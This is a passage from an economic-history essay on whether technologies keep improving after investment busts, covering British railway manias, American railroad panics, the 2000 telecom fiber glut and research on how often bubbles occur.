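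In both accounts, the technology was not at fault. Trains worked as well as their promoters had said, and the public wanted them, but investors had paid for far more railway than the traffic of 1850 could support.

### Traffic, fares and speed after the crash

Railway use kept growing through the bust. Railways carried 33.8 million passengers in the year to June 1845 and 66.8 million in the year to June 1850, according to Campbell and Turner. Passenger growth was slowest in the year to June 1849, at 4.2%, and then picked up. Receipts from goods rose by 166% over the same five years. Capacity also more than doubled, so trains reached many towns that had never had them. This fits Perez's idea of a technology spreading after a crash, although the spread of railways had begun well before the crash.

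The fare per mile is the best guide to unit cost. In 1843 the average established company charged 2.6 pence a mile in first class, 1.8 in second and 1.2 in third. By 1850 its fares had fallen by 15 to 25%, to 2.2, 1.5 and 0.9 pence. *Time is Money* (Leunig, 2006) gives fares for 1865 of 2.11, 1.55 and 1.01 pence. The two sets of figures cover different groups of lines, so small differences between them mean little, but fares appear to have fallen during the mania and its aftermath and then stayed roughly level for fifteen years.

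The timing suggests competition mattered more than better engineering. Rival routes had opened, and an Act of 1844 had required companies to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile. Consumer prices in general also fell by about a tenth between 1843 and 1850. So passengers gained, but much of their gain came at shareholders' expense. Odlyzko roughly estimates that investors lost a third of the capital they put into the mania, and that society lost only part of that.

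Speed is the closest thing to a measure of the technical frontier. Leunig calculated average speeds from printed timetables for 50 important and 222 minor routes, excluding trains on the important routes that a faster service overtook. Stagecoaches had averaged 7.8 miles per hour.

| Year | Important routes (mph) | Minor routes (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 22.7 | 17.8 |
| 1870 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| 1887 | 32.8 | 18.9 |
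| 1910 | 36.9 | 20.4 |

These speeds are based on straight-line distances between towns, so the trains were actually moving about 15% faster. Speeds on important routes rose steadily but not quickly, by about 1.1% a year in the twenty years after 1850, which included a second railway bust, and then by 0.8% and 0.5% a year in the next two periods. The series begins in 1850, so it can't show whether speeds were rising faster before the crash. Average timetable speeds also understate what the technology could do, since the best locomotives could go much faster than companies chose to run them every day.

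### The boom of the 1860s

After 1850, British investors shunned ordinary railway shares, whose owners get only the profit left after everyone else has been paid. But towns without a station still wanted one, and within about fifteen years Britain had built as much new railway as it had in the great mania. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that the boom absorbed about £170 million, nearly 20% of a year's GDP, most of it spent within four years. The network grew from 10,433 miles in 1860 to 15,537 in 1870.

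Promoters raised capital mainly by selling preference shares, which receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything, and debentures, which are loans to the company. Both had come through the 1840s well, largely because Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow. Of the capital that railways added between 1860 and 1870, only about a fifth came from ordinary shares, while half came from preference shares and the rest from debentures. As companies sold more of these supposedly safe securities, each one became riskier because there was proportionally less ordinary capital to take the first losses.

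Lawyers found ways around the remaining rules. Promoters had to deposit 8% of a line's proposed share capital with a court before Parliament would consider it. From 1861 a bank or insurer could make the deposit in its own name, so it ran little risk and promoters needed hardly any money of their own. Lawyers also devised the Lloyd's bond, named after the barrister John Horatio Lloyd. It was a railway's promise to pay for specific goods or work, so it was not legally a loan and the borrowing limit did not apply.

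A letter in a railway paper in 1862 described how a line with no real shareholders was financed. Some landowners, lawyers and engineers obtain an Act for the line. A contractor agrees to build it at a high price and takes the company's bonds as payment. The contractor gives the bonds to a bank as security for a loan and starts work. With half of its capital now raised on paper, the company may legally issue debentures, which also go to the contractor and then to the bank. When the money runs out, the line is half built and the bank has lent too much to stop lending.

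Promoters often planned lines to sell rather than to operate. A short line linking two big companies' networks would let either company take traffic from the other, so the promoters could invite both to bid for it. The chairman of the Great Western admitted in 1866 that his company had bought off too many such schemes.

The London finance house Overend, Gurney failed in May 1866, and railway shares fell that year and again in 1867. This bust was milder than the one in the 1840s, mainly because the new lines were a smaller addition to a much bigger network. Earnings on all railway capital fell from 4.37% in 1865 to 4.01% in 1867 and recovered to 4.83% by 1872. In the 1840s they had fallen from 5.48% to 3.31%.

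Capacity kept growing, at about 430 miles a year between 1867 and 1870 compared with about 570 in the first half of the decade. Railways earned a higher rate of return on more capital, which implies that use was growing too. Speeds on the main routes continued to rise. There is less evidence on unit cost, but in 1872 the Midland Railway began carrying third-class passengers on all its trains, which made fast journeys cheaper even without a cut in the fare per mile.

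After the crash, investors avoided the one kind of share they had lost money on, but they then lost money on related shares. This complicates the idea that a crash teaches investors to stay away.

### The American crashes of 1873 and 1893

In the United States, construction fell much faster. The banking house Jay Cooke & Company failed in September 1873 after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific, a planned line to the Pacific coast. American companies built more than 7,000 miles of railroad in the best year before the panic and fewer than 2,000 in 1875. The Northern Pacific itself stopped at the Missouri River for several years and reached the west coast only in 1883, a clear case of a bust delaying useful infrastructure. Yet by 1882 the country was building more than 11,000 miles a year, well above the old record.

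The panic of 1893 did more damage to companies. By the middle of 1894 nearly a quarter of American railroad mileage was in receivership, with court-appointed managers keeping the trains running while creditors argued. Bankers, above all J. P. Morgan, then rebuilt the bankrupt companies. Typically they swapped old bonds for new ones with lower interest, made shareholders put in more cash or lose their stake, and placed the voting shares with a few trustees for some years. They also combined lines, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's mileage.

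Freight traffic fell by about 14% in the year after the panic, passed its old level in 1896 and was about 50% above it by 1900. The average charge for moving a ton one mile had already fallen from about 2.6 cents in 1859 to about 0.88 cents in 1893. It fell further, to 0.73 cents, by 1900, although wholesale prices in general ended the decade roughly where they began. New construction stayed low for most of the 1890s, so the extra traffic went mainly over existing track.

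Better equipment made that possible. The economic historian Albert Fishlow, whose work includes *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* (1966), attributed at least half of the growth in American railroad productivity between the 1830s and 1910 to better rails, locomotives, cars and other equipment. Several of these improvements spread during hard times. Steel rails, which could bear heavier trains, replaced iron on most American track between the 1873 panic and 1890. A law passed two months before the 1893 panic required air brakes and automatic couplers. The depression may have slowed their installation, since regulators extended the deadline from 1898 to 1900, but the railroads did install them.

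Ownership of the lines affected rates as well as dividends. Lower interest bills let a reorganized railroad survive on lower rates, while consolidation gave it more power to resist cutting them. Rates stopped falling about when the big groups formed, but general prices were also rising by then, and it would be rash to attribute either trend to the bankers.

### How far the railway case reaches

Capability, in the sense of what a train could do, survived all four crashes. But railways had advantages that other technologies may lack.

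Once a railway branch connects two towns, it can earn money even if the company abandons the next branch. So when money ran short, companies could finish the sections that were nearly done and cancel the rest.

The assets also lasted. Iron rails wore out, but cuttings, bridges and tunnels served for generations, and railways usually paid for repairs and replacement rails from fares and freight charges rather than new investment. Britain could therefore cut investment by 78% and still have a larger network every year, as the stock and flow rule predicts for long-lived assets. A similar cut would do more harm to an industry whose customers do not yet cover the cost of replacing its equipment.

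Technical improvement did not depend much on construction budgets, either. The crashes mostly hit people financing new lines. Companies that were running trains had reasons to want better locomotives and stronger rails, and traffic revenue to pay for them.

Nobody knows what Britain would have built without the manias. In 1843 the *Economist* wrote that most of the great lines in England were already finished, so a calmer market might have added very little for years. Or Britain might have built more slowly and better. The historian Mark Casson designed a network that would have given Britain equivalent service on the eve of the First World War with 25–35% less track and cost. Odlyzko accepts that such savings were possible in principle but doubts that planners in 1845 could have achieved them, because almost everyone then misunderstood where traffic came from and how it would grow. He adds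 that investors rational enough to avoid the waste of the 1860s would have foreseen the poor returns and built very little.

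## Telecom fiber and the internet after 2000

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the potential capacity of US long-distance networks grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. The telecom companies' mistake was much larger than that of British railway investors in 1845, who expected about three times the revenue their railways went on to earn.

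Internet traffic kept growing after the telecom bust, carried on cheap cable whose owners had gone bankrupt, and people often cite this as proof that a technology trend can survive a bust. But the technical frontier advanced much more slowly than before. The amount of data that one fiber could carry doubled every year during the boom, but afterwards it grew by only about 20% a year.

### How the glut arose

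The 500-fold increase came from companies laying about five times as many miles of long-distance fiber and from better equipment that let each fiber carry about 100 times as much.

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as flashes of laser light. In 1990 a commercial system sent about 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second down each fiber. Wavelength multiplexing raises this rate by sending many colors of light at once, each with its own laser and stream of data. A device at one end of the fiber combines the colors, and another at the far end separates them.

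Engineers had known for years that one fiber could carry several colors of light, but found it too expensive. Light fades as it travels, so each color needed its own electronic repeater at every station along the route. The fiber amplifier removed most of that cost because it strengthens all the colors together, enough to offset 50 to 100 kilometers of fading. Alferness's *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990* dates the first commercial systems to the mid-1990s. They carried eight colors at 2.5 gigabits per second each, for a total of 20 gigabits per second. By 2002 a single fiber could carry 80 colors at 10 gigabits per second each, for a total of 800.

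A carrier can buy all of this in stages. It buries the cable first, adds amplifiers when it wants to use a strand, and buys transmitters one color at a time as customers appear. So the 500-fold figure describes what the networks could have carried with every strand and color in use, but nobody ever bought the equipment to do that.

The better equipment also made most of the new cable unnecessary. A 100-fold increase in the capacity of the fiber already in the ground in 1997 would have covered a fourfold rise in demand 25 times over. But a new company had to pay its rivals to use their cable, so many built their own. About 40 companies came to run backbones, the internet's main long-distance links.

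Demand grew only fourfold because the internet was still a small part of the network. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, his colleague at AT&T, estimated the shares and growth rates below for the end of 1997. The last column compounds those rates over four years.

| Type of traffic | Share of long-distance bandwidth | Yearly growth | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
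| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| All traffic | 100% | – | 399 |

The industry wrongly believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months and wrongly applied that rate to the whole network.

The three-month figure had once been true. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* shows that American internet traffic grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, as the World Wide Web spread, then went back to roughly doubling each year. The claim persisted after growth slowed, according to the trade magazine Laser Focus World. The telecom company WorldCom put it in a press release in February 1997 and was still making it in 2000. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, using data that ended in 1996.

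Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, which means growing 16-fold a year. The internet in the United States carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so at that rate it would have carried 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. The country had at most 150 million internet users. Each of them would have had to move 5 megabits per second, day and night, about 90 times what a dial-up modem could manage.

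Some people in the industry overstated traffic growth even though they had better data. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, while statistics on the exchange's own website showed that doubling had taken about 230 days. Others believed that new capacity would create its own demand. The Swiss research network SWITCH enlarged its transatlantic link several times in the late 1990s, yet traffic on the link grew no faster than about 100% a year.

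### Was it a bubble?

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) deny in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the episode was a bubble. There is a reasonable case for their view, starting with the dark fiber.

Fiber strands are cheap compared with digging trenches and buying the right to dig them, so it makes sense for carriers to bury cables with up to 432 strands and leave most of them unused. This may save money, even though the share of fiber in use will look absurdly low. The boom was also narrower than people remember, with extreme growth only in the long-distance networks. *Growth in the "New Economy"* found that US fiber miles overall grew by about 25% a year in the early 1990s and about 18% a year at the end of the decade. Local phone companies, which owned about two-thirds of the total, had slowed down.

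Global Crossing, one of the most notorious failures, forecast traffic growth correctly. Odlyzko (2023), who advised on some of the lawsuits that followed the crash, recalls in a message to network engineers that the company's original plan assumed traffic would double each year, which it did. But the company wrongly assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Many competitors got them, often inspired by the myth that traffic was growing much faster. This resembles the rational overbuilding that Barbarino and Jovanovic modelled, in which companies learn how large a market is only by building past its limit.

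This defense is hard to extend to the whole industry. Traffic could be measured, Coffman and Odlyzko had published their estimates in 1998, and simple arithmetic would have ruled out the popular growth rate. Uncertainty about demand explains why sensible companies might have built three or four times too much, but not why the industry prepared for 16-fold growth when the evidence showed doubling. Still, a company with a sensible plan could fail because its competitors had believed nonsense, so bankruptcy is weak evidence about a company's judgment.

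### The collapse in spending

*U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018* (Brogan, 2019) gives the annual capital expenditure of American telecom and cable companies in nominal dollars.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | – |
| 1997 | 65.0 | +18% |
| 1998 | 71.8 | +10% |
| 1999 | 91.8 | +28% |
| 2000 | 118.1 | +29% |
| 2001 | 111.5 | −6% |
| 2002 | 72.0 | −35% |
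| 2003 | 57.0 | −21% |
| 2004 | 57.5 | +1% |
| 2005 | 62.1 | +8% |

Spending fell by 52% in three years. According to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*, it held up in 2001 because carriers had signed two- or three-year building contracts that they could not easily get out of. Railway companies had likewise opened most of their new track after their shares crashed.

These totals include mobile phone networks and cable television, so spending on long-distance fiber must have fallen by more than half. The industry's total spending never returned to its old level. It was $102.4 billion in 2022, the most in any year since the boom, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), and $89.6 billion in 2024, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). Adjusting for inflation would make the gap much wider.

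Most phone company customers would hardly have noticed the crash. Total revenue from telecom services kept growing by 5 to 10% a year (Odlyzko 2002, *Roxane Googin's predictions and the telecom world*). The crash hit equipment makers and the long-distance carriers that had borrowed to buy their equipment. Global Crossing owed more than twice its yearly revenue, while SBC, a local phone company with an effective monopoly over its customers' lines, owed less than 40%. More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM. Equipment makers waited a long time for a recovery. A forecast in InternetNews' *U.S. Telecom Enjoys Wireless Lift* put fiber revenue in 2006 at only a little more than half its 2000 level.

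The dot-com collapse happened at the same time. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and businesses bought fewer computers. Falling prices, the price term in the stock and flow rule, reduced the effect of these cuts. Official quality-adjusted computer prices fell by an average of 17.6% a year in the 1990s (Doms 2003, *Communications Equipment*). If prices kept falling at that rate, a company that cut its computer budget by a quarter would still have been buying about 10% more computing power two years later.

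Buyers got the bankrupt networks for very little. Odlyzko's *Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths* reports that a transatlantic cable the carrier 360networks had built for $850 million sold for $18 million, or 2% of that. Columbia Ventures, a private American company, bought it. The conglomerate Tyco spent roughly $3 billion on an undersea network and sold it to the Indian carrier VSNL for $130 million. Global Crossing listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Less than two years later, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company.

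The cables kept working after they changed hands. Operators did switch off the first transatlantic fiber cable in 2002, but because it was obsolete, not because of a bankruptcy. Its total capacity was 560 megabits per second, about one-eighteenth of what a single wavelength of light carried on the newest cables.

### Traffic, prices and dark fiber

Internet traffic in the United States doubled in 2001 and grew by 85% in 2002, according to an analyst at the research firm RHK interviewed by Laser Focus World. The 2002 increase was still larger in absolute terms. If traffic was 100 at the end of 2000, it was 200 a year later and 370 a year after that. *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (2010) puts the average growth of US traffic over the decade from 2000 at close to 60% a year.

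That is a slowdown, though growth is still very fast. Traffic grows 110-fold in ten years at 60% a year, compared with about 1,000-fold at 100%. The difference may be smaller, because the estimates are rough. Odlyzko used "doubling" each year to mean growth of anywhere from 70 to 150%. *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (Optics & Photonics News, 2015), by the optical engineer Peter Winzer, gives 60% as a typical annual rate for North America since the late 1990s, with no break in 2001, and mentions reports of 20 to 90% for particular companies and regions.

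The bust probably didn't cause the slowdown in traffic growth, because long-distance networks had so much spare capacity. The sharpest slowdown came in 1997, while spending was still rising. Growth has continued to slow as the internet has matured, and one analyst recently estimated it at about 20% a year worldwide (Gazettabyte, *Is network traffic growth dwindling to a trickle?*).

Wholesale prices fell partly because the new owners had paid so little. The 360networks cable cost about $10 million a year to run and had equipment in place for 192 gigabits per second. To earn a 10% annual return on what it had spent, the company that built the cable needed $85 million a year plus running costs, or about $495,000 for each gigabit per second. The buyer needed only $1.8 million plus running costs, or about $61,000. The buyer could therefore charge 88% less for capacity on the same cable and earn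 the same rate of return.

Few buyers of bandwidth would have cared why the price fell. But an 88% price cut of this sort can happen only once. After that, unit cost can keep falling only if the equipment improves or the fixed costs are spread over more traffic.

Very little of the fiber was in use. The research firm TeleGeography estimated in about 2002 that carriers were using 10% of their long-distance fibers and only 10% of the available colors of light on those fibers, or 1% of the potential capacity. The share was also low on the routes into Chicago (1.3%) and in Europe (1.8%). Undersea cables have room for fewer fibers and colors, so the glut there was less extreme.

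| Undersea route | Capacity in use (terabits per second) | Potential capacity | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Asia | 1.1 | 30.6 | 4% |
| North to South America | 0.28 | 4.9 | 6% |
| Across the Pacific | 1.3 | 7.0 | 19% |
| Across the Atlantic | 2.7 | 12.3 | 22% |

The "in use" figure overstates how much capacity was needed to carry traffic, because it counts every wavelength with a transmitter at the end, whether or not it was busy. RHK's analyst thought that traffic took up only 5 to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped. Some of the unused capacity was deliberate, since carriers keep spare circuits in case a cable breaks and leave room for busy hours.

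Such a glut can take years to clear. If traffic uses 10% of the equipped capacity and grows by 60% a year, it will fill that capacity in about five years. If carriers have equipped only 1% of the potential capacity, they can keep adding transmitters for nearly ten years before they need new cable. Electronics makers should therefore recover well before cable makers, but neither should recover quickly.

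Events roughly fit that arithmetic. Tkach (2010) wrote in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* that the systems carriers had installed early in the decade were becoming full. In 2011 companies installed 19 million miles of fiber in the United States, the most since 2000. Many of those miles went to buildings and towns that the boom had never reached, so they don't show that the old routes were full.

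Winzer, in a review of fifty years of optical fiber, puts the growth of the world's fiber stock at 30% a year before 2000 and 15% a year afterwards, with almost no fiber going out of service. The stock and flow rule predicts this continued growth for an asset that hardly wears out.

However, an asset can last without being useful. Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that carriers left much of the fiber from around 2000 unlit because better fiber was on the market by the time they needed it. In at least some cases, they did use the empty conduits. Builders had often buried four and pulled cable through only one, so later owners could push new fiber through the other three without digging. Odlyzko says he would like firmer data on this, and nobody seems to know how much of the old fiber is still dark. If he is right, the boom's most durable legacy was its buried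 conduits, which stayed useful longer than the fiber and will certainly stay useful longer than AI chips.

### Why the frontier slowed down

Use and installed capacity grew more slowly after the bust but still grew fast. Growth in the capacity of a single fiber slowed much more. Commercial systems doubled their capacity every year for about five years during the boom. Winzer, interviewed by Tyrrell in *Q&A*, contrasts that 1990s growth with about 20% a year in the decade before the interview.

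Other figures also show growth slowing. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that the capacity of a fiber grew 10,000-fold in three decades but only tenfold in the last of them, or 41% a year for the first twenty years and 26% for the last ten. The best commercial systems carried 0.8 terabits per second in 2002 and about 20 in 2013, an increase of about a third a year. The rate after the bust was therefore between 20 and 35%, depending on the years and systems compared. Winzer, Essiambre and Tkach all worked at Bell Labs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Alferness gives an average of 100-fold per decade for the whole thirty years. That would compound to a million-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a 10,000-fold total, and the average hides any slowdown within the period.

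Capacity did not keep doubling every year as it had in the 1990s. At 20% a year, it grows sixfold in a decade, whereas annual doubling would have increased it 1,000-fold.

Traffic could grow faster than fiber technology improved because the glut had left carriers with spare capacity. In the decade after 2000, American traffic grew about 110-fold while each fiber's capacity grew about tenfold. Carriers had to make up the remaining factor of eleven by filling equipment they already had and lighting more strands. But lighting a second fiber means buying a second set of amplifiers and transmitters. Richardson and colleagues (2013) warn in *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* that cost and power consumption then rise in proportion to capacity. Dark fiber could therefore keep use growing without lowering the cost of each bit the way a better laser or receiver could.

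Why did the frontier slow? Physical limits are the explanation that engineers now discuss most. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the number of bits a signal can carry depends on how far it stands out from the noise:

bits per symbol = log₂(1 + *S/N*)

*S/N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power, and a symbol is one pulse of light. A ratio of 316, which Winzer treats as typical, allows about 8.3 bits per symbol. To double that to 16.6, engineers would have to raise the ratio to about 100,000. Turning up the laser does not raise the ratio that far, because the signal gets worse above a certain power. Strong light changes the way glass carries it, and the colors start to distort one another.

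This limit can't explain what happened in 2001. The best commercial fiber then carried 0.8 terabits per second, and the industry later reached 20 in the same kind of glass, so at least a 25-fold improvement was still possible. Winzer expected the limit to become a problem in the 2010s, when customers would want systems that carried 75 terabits per second over 1,000 kilometers, which he considered fundamentally impossible with the usual band of wavelengths.

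Tkach gives a different reason. He writes that interest and investment in long-distance optical technology diminished after the equipment market collapsed, largely because the installed systems had such enormous capacity. So research money did shrink, but mostly because carriers had no use for what it would have produced. The fate of one of the boom's inventions supports his explanation. Engineers had learned to use a second band of longer wavelengths, which added room for more colors. The technology worked, but by 2002 its only real customer was the Japanese carrier NTT, whose older fiber could not use the ordinary band properly.

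The timing suggests that growth in communication capacity had also slowed before the crash. Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues (2016), in *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch*, plotted the highest capacity demonstrated, in laboratories as well as in service, over 500 years of signalling from beacons onwards. The growth rate surged between 1987 and 1995, then fell, reaching its lowest point around 2001. They remark that this rise and fall seems to have foreshadowed the dot-com crash. Telecom spending rose every year until 2000, so a lack of money can't have started the decline. Their growth rates are averages over at least two years, which makes the dates imprecise, and they warn that cause and effect are hard to establish.

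A likely reason for the early decline is that wavelength multiplexing offered a large one-time gain. Once the amplifier existed, going from one color to eight, and then to 80, was fairly easy. But an amplifier works over a limited range of colors. When that range was full, engineers had to pack more bits into each color, which was harder.

They eventually did it by reviving coherent detection, in which the receiver measures the full wave of the light, not just its brightness, and can therefore read several bits from each pulse. Researchers had worked on this in the 1980s and dropped it in the early 1990s, when the fiber amplifier gave them an easier way forward. It came back in the 2000s because digital chips had become fast enough to clean up the signal, and by 2010 the industry had a standard for sending 100 gigabits per second on one color of light. The optical industry did not pay for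 most of the progress in chips that made this possible. In the terms used earlier, this progress depended on time and not on the industry's own output, so the best systems kept improving through a decade of weak sales.

The bust probably caused part of the slowdown, mainly because the glut took away the customers for better equipment, though it seems fairly clear that annual doubling would have ended anyway. No one knows how much the bust contributed. Finding out would require comparing research teams that lost their funding with similar teams that kept it, as Nanda and Nicholas did for the Depression.

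### Why cheap long-distance capacity did not reach homes

By 2002 a carrier could move data across the United States for almost nothing. Odlyzko estimated that average traffic on all the country's internet backbones was about 300 gigabits per second, less than half of what one well-equipped fiber could carry. The shortage was in the last stretch of wire between the network and the customer, and most American households that used the internet still dialed in over a phone line.

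Long-distance transport is a tiny part of the cost of a home connection. In January 2005 the average American downloaded roughly 1,000 megabytes a month, a steady flow of about 0.003 megabits per second. If all of it had crossed the Atlantic on the 360networks cable, and the cable had been one-third full on average, that person's share of the cable's cost would have been about $4.60 a year at the original construction cost and about 57 cents at the bankruptcy price. A broadband subscription at the time of the bust cost $40 to $50 a month, or $480 to $600 a year. The cable builder's collapse might therefore have saved a household about $4 a year.

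Most of the money goes into the edges of the network, where each line serves one customer. Odlyzko (2002) put the capital cost of adding a subscriber over copper wire or television cable at about $2,000. The electronics on those lines were getting cheaper, but the labor of digging up streets and wiring buildings was not. He described the cost of the final few hundred feet as remarkably stable and high. Wavelength multiplexing doesn't reduce that cost, because it adds capacity that a single house doesn't need.

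City networks had the same problem on a larger scale. TeleGeography found that in the six most competitive American metropolitan markets, the links within the cities had only half the bandwidth of the long-distance links passing through those cities. Connecting a commercial building to fiber often took a year.

Competition was also weaker in local networks. Dozens of companies could sell capacity between New York and Chicago, but a household usually had one phone company and one cable company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 aimed to change this by letting new firms compete for local customers. Most of those firms failed in the bust, which left the old local phone companies more secure than before. In local service, the bust slowed the spread of the technology by removing challengers that might have forced prices down.

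Home broadband still spread, at a pace that had little to do with the fiber glut. The number of American households with broadband roughly tripled in 2001, when telecom capex was already falling, because phone and cable companies could upgrade wires they already owned and cover the cost from monthly bills. Broadband spread faster in South Korea, where prices were much lower and over half of households had it by the end of 2001. By January 2005 the average South Korean was downloading about 5,500 megabytes a month, more than five times as much as the average American. Both countries had plenty of long-distance capacity, so how much people used depended on their local connections and the price.

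Slow connections to homes also prolonged the glut. Households on dial-up could use little backbone capacity, however cheap it was, and video services that would have used the spare fiber had to wait until enough homes could receive them. Before the worst of the crash, Odlyzko had predicted that, with so much fiber in the ground, the last mile and delays in setting up new connections would become the main limits on the internet's growth.

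## Comparisons across many technologies, including those that stalled

People who argue that technologies survive busts usually point to railways and the internet, which are famous because they succeeded. Few historians write about technologies that lost their investors and never recovered, so a list of well-known busts will contain too many recoveries, a problem known as survivorship bias.

People who remember recoveries more often than stalls can greatly overestimate how often technologies recover from a bust. Suppose 100 technologies go through a bust and 40 recover. If people remember nine in ten of the recoveries but only one in ten of the stalls, they will remember 36 recoveries and 6 stalls, and think that 86% of technologies recover instead of 40%.

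*The Bubble Triangle*, a chapter by the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner, notes that many bubbles have accompanied transformative technologies, such as railways, bicycles, cars, fiber optics and the internet. These examples are good evidence that a bubble can pay for something useful, but they don't show how often that happens, because all of these technologies succeeded.

### Counting booms and busts

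The business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, chose their technologies first and then looked for booms, so that they could compare technologies that boomed with those that didn't. They liken studying only the booms to studying only what champion racehorses eat. If most winners ate more oats than vegetables, that wouldn't show that oats helped them win, because the losers may have eaten the same. They started with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, developed a theory of what causes bubbles, and then tested it on 30 more recent technologies.

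Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise and fall in share prices a boom and bust episode, and they require a larger swing if the shares are normally volatile. They count an episode as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors also bought in, encouraged by a popular story about the technology. They found booms and busts in radio and, to a lesser degree, in television and the telephone, but none in insulin, lasers or polyester. Those three succeeded anyway, which counts against the view that important technologies need a mania to fund them.

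This sample is much better than a list of famous bubbles, but it still favors successful technologies. The 58 innovations come from research on long waves in the economy, where economists listed them because they seemed important. The list includes a few disappointments, such as the Wankel rotary engine, which never replaced the ordinary piston engine. Deciding what counts as a bubble also requires judgment. New shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company sold for $50 in mid-1879 and $600 a few months later. The shares of its successor doubled between October 1881 and March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884 and then recovered part of the loss. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether to call this a bubble.

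*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) relied less on judgment. It used statistical tests to look for bubbles in the share prices of the companies that sold each of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. The tests found bubbles for 37 of the innovations (73%). Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical and more visible to the public. In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), Alina Sorescu criticizes earlier research for judging bubbles by hindsight.

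The companies' shares still beat the market when measured from the start of the bubble to its end. An innovation can therefore leave its company worth more even after a crash. But the sample includes only innovations brought to market by a company with traded shares, which excludes many failures. The choice of innovations matters too. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), an earlier version of the study, covered only 16.

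*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports the largest count, and the only one that concentrates on physical construction. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had a boom that needed a physical buildout, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

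Their article does not give a threshold for a boom or a bust. If Gildea identified busts partly by falling share prices, the 58% is partly a product of the definition. It also does not measure how far construction fell, which matters more for capacity. Share prices are also a poor guide to the earlier centuries, when few companies had traded shares. The three-in-four figure is a serious but rough warning, and it does not give the probability of an AI bust.

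How common bubbles appear to be can depend on how they are defined. In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) set their price rules in advance and concluded that bubbles are extremely rare. In one test, an industry had to return at least 100% in two years, both before and after adjusting for the market. They found 52 such booms between 1871 and 1938 and 48 in data that start in 1926. After these booms, prices were roughly flat on average. Crashes were more common than usual, but so were further large gains.

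Goetzmann and colleagues found 394 three-year periods in which prices in the American market as a whole rose by at least 50%. Within five years, prices had lost the entire gain in 50 of those cases and had risen by another 50% or more in 144. The periods overlap, so a single crash can appear many times and the 394 cases are not independent.

The gap between "extremely rare" and 73% comes largely from where the researchers start. Sorescu and colleagues start with an innovation and search its history for a rise followed by a fall, while Goetzmann and colleagues start with a rise and look at what happened next. The second approach matches the position of someone in the middle of a boom. But a crash among the few companies that depend on a new technology may not show up in a broad industry index, so the lower figure should not much reassure those companies' shareholders.

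None of these studies measures whether the technology kept improving after the bust, and share prices are a bad substitute for that measure. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America peaked at $568 in September 1929, fell to $15 in 1932 and did not return to their peak until the 1960s, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. But the proportion of American households with a radio rose from about 40% to about 80% during the 1930s.

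Research on patents comes a little closer. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied more than a million patents and found that during bubbles an innovation raises its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justify. The study followed companies' sales, profits and productivity for up to five years, according to the Carlson School of Management, where Loualiche teaches. In UCLA Anderson Review's summary, the economists say that speculation does not much change what companies produce or how good their patents are. That suggests bubble-era inventions are about as useful as others. But the study compares inventions made inside and outside bubbles, and offers little evidence about research after the money has gone.

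### One technology in two cities

Electric lighting shows why it matters where one looks for a stall. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. Rich local businessmen funded his company, mostly held on to their shares and expected to profit from the business itself. In London, the same technology set off the speculation of 1882 that Janeway describes. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the London Stock Exchange, which listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares before they had the money to pay for them.

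After the crash, London went without electric light well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it. The crash was probably not the only reason, since gas companies wanted to keep out a competitor and helped Parliament pass a restrictive law. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that British companies missed years of experience with the technology, and that this loss is hard to quantify.

Electric lighting did not stall, because other countries continued to develop it. A researcher who looked only at Britain would record a failure, even though development worldwide hardly paused. For more recent busts, it is therefore also useful to ask whether the loss of money caused what followed, whether another country or funder carried on, and whether world production kept growing.

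### Nuclear power in the United States

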